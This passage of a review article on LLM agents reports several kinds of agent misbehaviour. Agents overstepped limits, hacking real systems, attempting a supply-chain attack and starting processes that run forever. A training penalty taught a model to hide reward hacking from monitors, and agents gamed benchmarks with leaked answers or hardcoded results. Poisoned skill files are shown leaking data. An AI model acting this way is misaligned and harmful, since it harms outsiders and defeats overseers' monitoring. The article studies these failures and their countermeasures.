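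Sharing skills this way is more flexible than giving AutoGPT a copy of Voyager's library, because the agents could adapt a skill to a different machine. But Ash passed on its corrupted constitution just as readily. An agent that accepts useful advice from another agent also needs a way to recognise bad advice, which friendly conversation doesn't provide.

Skill files shared between strangers carry the same risk. Schmotz and colleagues (2025), cited by Shapira and colleagues, showed that very simple instructions hidden in an Agent Skill can lead an agent to leak private data. A skill file is meant to tell the agent what to do, so the agent has no obvious reason to treat a harmful line differently from the lines around it. A check like Voyager's would not help much, because it tests only whether the task is complete. A malicious skill for converting documents could pass by converting them correctly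 while also sending copies to someone else.

Skills can become less safe without an attacker. The untested rewrites that Guo and colleagues studied mostly removed details that the models would not have written themselves. A company's own safety rule, such as a ban on refunds above $500 without a manager's approval, is that kind of detail. The study measured task success, so it doesn't show whether safety rules disappear as quickly, but a developer who lets an agent edit its own instructions should keep such rules in a file the agent can't change.

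### The endless loop that a person kept going

During the study, two of the agents seemed to be stuck answering each other forever. Their owner panicked and shut one of them, Flux, down. The team later discovered that a user had stepped in every few messages and prompted them to write more. Shapira and colleagues report this openly and call the shutdown an overreaction. They then tried four ways of creating a real loop:

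| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Check for recently changed files until nothing has changed | Ash stopped after about three minutes |
| Write the time of each check into a file, and watch that same file | Ash started two background programs that would run forever, and reported that the setup was complete |
| Compare notes with another agent | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but ended the conversation after about six minutes |
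| Answer each of the other agent's messages with thoughts and a follow-up question | Ash and Flux talked for at least nine days |

The nine-day conversation between Ash and Flux is less alarming than it sounds. They were following an instruction that had no end point, and they used about 60,000 tokens in total, less than an average chat history in LongMemEval, or fewer than 7,000 a day. Still, someone other than the owner had started the conversation, and nothing in the software would have stopped it. CAMEL's cap of 40 messages, though crude, would have ended it.

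The background programs are the more serious problem because they keep running after the conversation ends. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop later. It then offered to build a larger version and left the existing two running. The owner would have had to know about them to turn them off.

### Agents on the live internet

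Isolation and consent protected outsiders in *Agents of Chaos*, at least most of the time. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found that agents in its cybersecurity tests had been acting against real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately made the test conditions permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.

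AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges, according to figures from the technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. AISI knows of no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5, went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. *Agents of Chaos* gives no comparable rates, but these apply to hacking tests without the usual safeguards, not to ordinary use.

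In the worst case, described by AISI (2026), Mythos 5 attempted to corrupt software that other people rely on (a supply-chain attack). It submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

In another run, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an agent published the login details of its own GitHub account so that other agents taking the same test could use it. It later wrote them instructions on how to coordinate. This amounted to a shared memory on a public website, outside the agents' architecture. An agent built without memory may still be able to leave notes for the next one if both can write to the same place.

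Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar incidents from the company's own tests, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found two recurring problems: Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and it was willing to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. In the incident that concerned the company most, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed.

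A false belief about being in a simulation can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists milder cases from other tests and from the company's own work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data restricted by an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to bypass the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the impact was minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the hacking incidents.

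The loop that Reflexion and Voyager use may encourage this behavior. In Voyager, when the game returns an error message, GPT-4 rewrites its program and tries again. A website that refuses access also returns an error message, and an agent that has learned to treat errors as faults to fix may look for another way in when it should stop. This is a conjecture. The incidents don't isolate the effect of memory or self-reflection, because they involved different models and tools, and nobody ran the same tasks with and without these features.

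### Reading an agent's reasoning

Reflexion's proposal to monitor an agent's notes depends on the notes accurately describing what the agent is doing. Even in 2023 they didn't always do so. The note about the mug and the lamp gave the wrong reason for the failure. That error was unintentional, but training can also cause an agent to leave relevant information out of what it writes.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how this happened at Google. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less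 frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start and that number had grown by the same 26%, someone who read all the reasoning would have missed 11 shortcuts at the start and 46 out of 126 at the end. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

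In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, though this is only one comparison between small runs. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Reflexion doesn't have this problem because it never trains the model, but its notes would come under similar pressure if a developer later trained the model to write notes that reviewers approve of. Some models may also be able to leave things out of their reasoning when instructed to. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

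An agent's reasoning can also include the relevant facts and still be misleading. In the AISI incident, one agent wrote that it was probably "actually in 2026" and that GitHub was real, but still concluded that the developers on GitHub were part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation and found that the model frequently used invalid arguments to reach this conclusion. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

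A person reading only the conclusion would think the model had made an honest mistake about where it was. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder, and recommend that testers count the bad behaviour as evidence even if the model wrote that everything was simulated. I expect the same difficulty with Reflexion's notes, since a model that explains its failures badly may do the same with its intentions.

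### Which precautions had an effect

The simplest precaution is to tell the agent not to harm outsiders, but that may not be enough. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 often attacked even where it answered, when asked, that real people would be harmed.

Shinn and colleagues' advice to isolate the agent has held up better, provided that someone checks the isolation. AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests, and Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. An agent without a connection can't attack a stranger's website, whatever it writes in its reasoning. But Anthropic's four hacking incidents happened in an environment that was already supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security as well as the models' conduct,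 and describes changes to containment and monitoring.

Isolation also makes an assistant less useful if its job is to answer email or buy train tickets. Such an agent needs some access, and its owner can use the log that Park and colleagues recommended to find out what it did. Anthropic's search of its own records gives some idea of how well this works. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts, from runs with internet access, which came to light only in August. That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

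Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is encouraging, but four incidents is a small number to test a search on, and reviewing logs only uncovers harm after it has happened. AISI's security team was quicker, noticing unusual data leaving the research systems on 28 July, three days after the agents' activity had begun. Data transfers are useful to monitor because the record of them doesn't depend on the agent's own description.

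Checking identity outside the conversation seems worthwhile for agents that talk to many people. Ash stopped the impostor by comparing account numbers in the one channel where it had that information. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions so that it is available in every channel. They expect this to be harder across services that have no such number, and an agent that can edit its own instructions could still be talked into changing the number.

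## What the four evaluations had in common, and how reliability is measured now

Even if the damage an agent can do is limited, users still need to know how often it will do its job. The four 2023 papers provide only a partial answer, because most of their results come from one or a few runs.

| System | Judge of success | Compared with | Runs | Cost reported | Harm measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
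| Generative Agents | 100 people ranking interview answers; records of the simulation | Versions with less memory; crowdworkers | One two-day simulation | Thousands of dollars | None |
| CAMEL | People's votes; GPT-4 | One reply from GPT-3.5 | One conversation for each of 200 tasks | No total | None |
| Reflexion | A game's signal, an answer key or hidden tests | The same model without notes | One per main result, with up to 12 tries at each household task | No total | None |
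| Voyager | Items and tools in the game | Three adapted agents; versions with a part removed | Three per agent | Price of GPT-4 relative to GPT-3.5, but no total | None |

None of the four papers compared systems at equal cost. This affected the results for CAMEL, which was compared with a single reply, and Reflexion, which did worse than simple retries in a later rerun that counted costs.

Reflexion and Voyager both relied on GPT-4's judgement while they worked, but Reflexion's programming scores came from hidden tests and Voyager's item counts came from the character's inventory. If Voyager's critic had approved every failed program, the agent's item count would probably have gone down. CAMEL's votes and Smallville's believability ratings had no such external check and depended on what the judges valued. The researchers could, however, check attendance at the Smallville party by counting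 who turned up.

An external check also has to test the right thing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions. Task validity means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the attempt succeeded. CAMEL's votes lack outcome validity because a judge could prefer a film-editing tool that didn't suggest any cuts. Voyager's item count accurately records what the agent collected, but it has weaker task validity as a test of lifelong learning because GPT-4 already knew a lot about Minecraft.

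### What one or three runs can show

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. With three runs, the intervals are very wide:

| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29–100% |
| 1 of 3 | 1–91% |
| 0 of 3 | 0–71% |

The 29% comes from solving p³ = 0.025, where 0.025 is the conventional cut-off at each end of a 95% interval. An agent with a true success rate of 29% would succeed three times in a row about 2.5% of the time.

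Wang and colleagues found that Voyager made diamond tools in one of three runs with its skill library and in none of three without it. The confidence intervals for the two success rates overlap from 1% to 71%, so the result can't show whether the skill library made a difference. If the same proportions had held over 15 runs each, with five successes against none, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. Pooling the full system's original runs with later reruns on other models gives four successes in 15 and narrows its interval to about 8–55%, assuming the choice of model made little difference.

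Three runs are enough to compare two agents when the difference is very large. Voyager's worst run collected more than twice as many items as AutoGPT's best, a gap too large for luck to plausibly explain. A single run shows little more than that something is possible. One success in one attempt, such as Isabella's party, is compatible with any true success rate above 2.5%.

Reflexion was tested on many more tasks. A score on 164 programming problems is a fairly precise average, but it doesn't show whether the agent would solve the same problem again. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates this variation between repeated runs from differences between tasks and from uncertainty in the resulting estimate.

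### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The measure pass^k is the chance that *k* independent runs of a task all succeed. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs, which pass@k measures, is almost 100%.

Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task *n* times and counting the *c* successes. *WRIT* (2026) gives the formula for one task as C(c, k) / C(n, k), which is then averaged over all tasks. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45, or about 0.62.

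Reflexion's 97% on household tasks is much closer to pass@k, because Shinn and colleagues plot a running total of tasks solved in at least one trial, which can never fall. The 97% doesn't measure the share of tasks that the agent would complete every time.

The right measure depends on the job. If an agent is looking for a proof and a proof checker can identify a valid one, a single success is enough. If the agent is issuing refunds, every run has consequences, so pass^k is more relevant.

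The customer-service benchmark τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024 to measure how often an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, but it succeeded on all eight attempts only 25% of the time. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-4o, it would have succeeded on all eight only about 2% of the time. It must therefore have succeeded reliably on some tasks and only sometimes or never on others.

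Newer models still show a large gap. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to an application. Software checked the final state of the company's records and rejected any attempt with wrong, missing or extra changes. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method of simulating physical systems by dividing them into small pieces. The results, in percent, include:

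| Test and model | At least one success | Average run | Every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks, 20 runs: Claude Opus 5 | – | 66.5 | 47.5 |
| Business tasks, 20 runs: Kimi-K3 | – | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| Business tasks, 20 runs: Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4 | 51.7 | 10.9 |
| Scientific coding, 3 runs: Claude Opus 5 | 96.5 | – | 77.1 |

Claude Opus 5 completed nearly half of the business tasks in every run and averaged about 36% on the rest. Qwen's average was only 15 points lower, but it was far less dependable, succeeding in some runs and failing in others on 78% of the tasks. Some of this variation may come from the simulated customers, whose replies can differ between runs. Many failed attempts ended normally after valid changes to the records, so an owner who only watched for error messages would have missed these failures.

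Coding agents have the same problem. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores were two to three times as high when agents had to succeed in at least one of three tries as when they had to succeed in all three.

An average can hide this inconsistency. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran 50 tasks that already had a recorded score. Where scores varied, the reruns tended to do worse on tasks with a recorded success and better on tasks with a recorded failure. These changes almost cancelled out, so the average barely moved. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once in the reruns, only 12 passed every time.

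### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one kind of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into 12 measures. They tested 15 models on the GAIA questions and on τ-bench's airline tasks. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

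| Dimension | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, actions and costs | Modest for all models, including the newest |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, format changes and rewording | High for failures and formats, but uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | Better average confidence, but little progress at spotting individual failures on GAIA |
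| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how severe the violations are | Fewer violations, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

For each task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan originally reported scores from 0.30 to 0.75 in *New Paper*, but an error in the formula had given zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree. The corrected scores in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range from 0.55 to 0.87.

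An agent that fails a task in five attempts out of five also scores 1 for outcome consistency on that task. The least accurate agent in the tracker solves 16.7% of its tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than most of the others. Consistency is therefore useful only alongside accuracy. An owner can use it to see whether the agent fails on the same tasks each time, in which case people can take over those tasks.

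The agents were inconsistent even though Rabanser and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. Small rounding differences that vary with server load can still change which token is most likely, and one different token early in a run can lead to a different search or program. Setting the temperature to zero, as Voyager did for everything except its curriculum, doesn't make one run representative.

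Predictability combines calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that it reports more confidence on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. An agent that solves 75% of its tasks and always reports 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. The tracker's most accurate agent solves 80% of its tasks but has a discrimination score of only 0.54.

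Some of the 2023 results fit these dimensions. Voyager's three item counts are a small test of consistency. Shinn and colleagues came close to measuring predictability when they counted the wrong programs that had passed the model's own tests. Choi and colleagues later found that Smallville was sensitive to small prompt changes, which is a lack of robustness.

For safety, Rabanser and colleagues calculate

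risk = share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

Low-severity violations count as 0.25, medium ones as 0.5 and high ones as 1. An agent with low-severity violations on 4% of tasks therefore has the same risk score, 0.01, as an agent with high-severity violations on 1%. A company might accept the first agent but not the second, so it needs to know both how often violations occur and how severe they are. The researchers also keep safety out of the overall reliability score, so that good results elsewhere can't offset rare but serious failures. GPT-4o judged the violations and their severity, so these scores are less certain than a check of the final records would be.

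### Shortcuts and faulty tests

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks and used an LLM to search the records for behaviour that the scores had missed. Some agents used the wrong credit card to book a flight. On web tasks, an agent that leaks a customer's card details scores zero, the same as an agent that gives no answer, although only the leak harms the customer.

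Agents also passed tests without doing the work. In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answers online. Others wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. One agent that came with τ-bench had real test questions among the examples in its prompt, which the researchers discovered only after paying for its runs.

Rabanser and colleagues had similar trouble with GAIA. Their software left the correct answers in a folder that the agent could open, and in many runs the agent went straight to a copy of the benchmark on the web. They closed both loopholes before publishing the final results. On τ-bench, they used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Removing the faulty tasks made the agents look better calibrated, since confident correct answers were no longer marked wrong.

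Finding such problems takes money as well as care. The leaderboard's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each, and running every task five times would cost about $200,000. Paying for more reasoning didn't reliably make the agents more accurate. Accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons, though these used models from 2025 and earlier.

### Whether reliability has kept up with capability

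Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy improved greatly over 24 months but reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

The least and most accurate agents in the tracker show where the gains came from:

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
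|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Most of the difference in overall reliability comes from calibration. Robustness was already close to its maximum and had little room to improve. An overall score of 0.85 is not a success rate, and there is no natural standard for how much reliability should rise with a given gain in accuracy. The evidence that reliability lags is strong for consistency and discrimination, but comparing the two overall scores is less informative.

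The answer also depends on what reliability means. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures so that higher accuracy wouldn't automatically raise them, but it does automatically raise pass^k. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 50% to 80%, its chance of five successes in a row rises from 3% to 33%. Measured by pass^k, agents have probably become much more reliable. Claude Opus 5's 47.5% over 20 runs looks far better than GPT-4o's 25% over eight, though the tasks were different and the tracker doesn't yet include Opus 5.

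Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that unpredictable failures would matter less if they became rare enough, but think this would take an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes work without supervision. An agent with 99% accuracy per case would get through 100 cases without a mistake only 37% of the time, compared with 90% of the time at 99.9% accuracy. They note that a straight-line projection of their February results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they don't expect this because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

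Much lower reliability can be acceptable when a person reviews the work before it takes effect. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion from a coding agent, but a customer who receives the wrong refund has to notice the mistake and complain.
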